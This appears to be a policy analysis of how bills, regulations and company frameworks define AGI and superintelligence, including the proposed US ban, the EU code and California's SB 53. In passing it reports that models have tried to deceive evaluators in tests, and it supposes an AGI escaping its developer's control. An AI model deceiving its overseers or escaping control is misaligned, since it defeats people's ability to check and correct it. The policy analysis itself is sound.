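The week before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years.

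The first part of that definition is much broader than Bostrom's, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. The bill would ban a machine slightly better than people in most fields, although many researchers would call it an AGI. The second part would cover any system that could cause a particular harm, even a narrow one.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions. Banning precursors would let officials act before a superintelligence exists, while a ban can still work. But models have already tried to deceive their evaluators in tests, so a court that applied the list literally might have to ban some existing systems.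 The ban's reach would depend largely on how a new Department of Artificial Intelligence interpreted the list.

The bill would pause the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until that department had enough staff and had issued safety rules. Training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be illegal during the pause. The EU would require the developer to assess and report the model's risks, and California's SB 53 would not apply to it.

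Both bills were still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but describe its plans for AI as unclear. Even if united, Democrats could not override a veto alone, since that takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Trump has already ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

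The Sanders and Casar bills resemble the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement imposed no penalties, so it didn't need a proxy or a threshold, and people who disagreed about what superintelligence is could all sign it. Sanders and Casar had to specify what developers must stop doing, so they used a list of capabilities and an amount of computing power, much as legislators who weren't seeking a ban had done.

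### Company thresholds and the Microsoft contract

AI companies have their own thresholds, which often concern AI that can do AI research. In METR's view, Anthropic's July 2026 models might already have crossed one of these, the early warning threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a more measurable test. A model would reach the most serious level for self-improvement if it helped to produce a generation's worth of model progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. A company can check this against its own records without deciding whether the model is an AGI, but only after research has run at five times its 2024 speed for months.

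Some of OpenAI's newer rules depend on a model's stage of development. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These rules do not depend on anyone recognizing a dangerous capability in time.

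SB 53 gives some company thresholds legal force. A large developer must publish a plan describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and it must follow that plan. It can weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Voluntary promises can also gain legal weight. On the day Trump renamed AI, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that they agreed to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Arnold & Porter warns that such commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. For example, if an unaudited model caused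 serious damage, a court might ask why its developer had not hired an auditor when its competitors had.

The best-known private rule about AGI is a commercial term unrelated to safety. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI under an agreement that it would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI built. Fletcher and Khan report that leaked documents showed the companies had tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. A profit figure is easier to check than a level of intelligence, but the companies still had to decide which profits counted. Profit is also a poor proxy for danger, because a model could be very dangerous before it earned anything.

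Under the clause, OpenAI could gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025 the two companies made the decision fairer by announcing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, which made a declaration less important. Fletcher and Khan think a threshold of this kind may still reward companies for postponing a declaration or describing their models' abilities vaguely.

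A government that wrote AGI into law would create similar incentives. If a developer had to stop work when it reached AGI, it would have a strong reason to look for tasks its model could not do, so that it could claim it had not reached AGI.

### Whether duration has any legal role

The table compares what the four main public texts mention. The texts on the Pentagon's committee and the proposed ban both name a future AI system. Only the EU's rules explicitly take irreversibility into account.

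| Text | Future system | Capability | Computing power | Harm | Duration or irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | None | High-impact capabilities | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Four specified risks, and others that companies identify | Helps to identify risks and sets one reporting deadline |
| California's SB 53 | None | Companies set their own thresholds | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None |
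| Section 1535 of the defense law | AGI, undefined | None | None | Misuse and threats from adversaries | None |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence | Weapons design, deception, self-modification | At least 10²⁵ operations, for the pause | Destroying or disempowering humanity | Only implied |

The code of practice lists being "difficult or impossible to reverse" as one characteristic that can help identify a systemic risk. This includes lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. Companies can count a risk as systemic without this characteristic. Irreversibility has a more definite effect after an incident. BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company has two days to report a model that has caused "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, compared with five days for a serious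 cybersecurity breach. A company may not know within two days whether the damage is permanent, so the safest course is to report any major disruption by the earlier deadline.

Because the definition in California's law requires a single incident to cause the harm, it can cover a brief disaster but miss a lasting one. If an AGI escaped its developer's control and caused a crash that destroyed more than $1 billion in property, it would meet the definition even if the economy recovered in two years. A regime that used AI surveillance to stay in power for a century might never cause enough harm in a single incident to qualify. Gradual disempowerment would probably not qualify either, since it could happen without any single incident causing it. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so it would not cover a lawful federal surveillance program, however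 long it lasted.

The EU code does better on paper because it lists concentration of power as an example of a risk that companies should consider. But a risk counts as systemic only if it comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk of a government using ordinary face recognition to stay in power would not meet that condition.

Legislators have a good reason to measure harm in deaths and dollars rather than years. Investigators can count the victims of an incident within weeks, but nobody can establish in time that a regime will last a century. A more practical test than duration is whether people could still undo the change. The EU's definition of loss of control already comes close to this test, since it depends on whether people can still modify a model or shut it down. Legislators could apply the same test to a government's use of AI, for example by asking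 whether courts could still order officials to switch off a surveillance system and whether those officials would have to obey.

### Objections to naming AGI in law

One objection is that such laws are premature. Maas warns that if legislators fix a definition before they understand a technology, the definition may be hard to correct. Terms such as AGI can also make advanced AI sound inevitable, so people discuss how to cope with it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. Kolt replies that there are strong reasons to doubt that superintelligence is feasible or desirable, but that it is still prudent to consider how it would affect the law.

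The objection is stronger against some duties than others. If AGI never arrives, the Pentagon will have held some unnecessary meetings, and California will still have useful reports about models that help people make weapons. A mistaken ban could set medical research back by years and send people to prison. It therefore makes sense to accept a vague term in laws that require meetings or reports, but to demand a precise one in bans. Legislators can also limit the damage from a mistaken law by giving it an expiry date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider this for detailed rules on autonomous weapons, with a first period of one or two years. The same approach would suit rules on AGI.

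Critics also fear that rules about future dangers would protect the largest companies from competition. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reports that some skeptics expect doomsday warnings to lead to regulations that favor technology giants. Yann LeCun considers centralized control of AI the biggest danger, because he thinks AI will determine what information people see.

SB 53 is a weak example of this, since its most demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Not all large companies welcomed it, either. An analysis by the California Assembly lists TechNet, a technology trade group, among the organizations that opposed the bill unless it was amended, though some of them may not have had time to react to the latest changes. The EU code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. The main danger there is that the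 threshold will stay at 10²⁵ operations while training gets cheaper, so that rules intended for about ten companies will reach many smaller ones that can less easily afford to comply.

The criticism is stronger against the proposed pause. Developers could not train new advanced systems or release finished ones, but the provisions that The Standard describes would not take existing products off the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling the models they had already released, while a start-up with a better model in development would have nothing to sell until the new department issued its rules. The established companies might still oppose the pause because they could not improve their models. Congress could treat newcomers more equally by also suspending sales of existing advanced models, but that would take away services that many people and businesses depend on.
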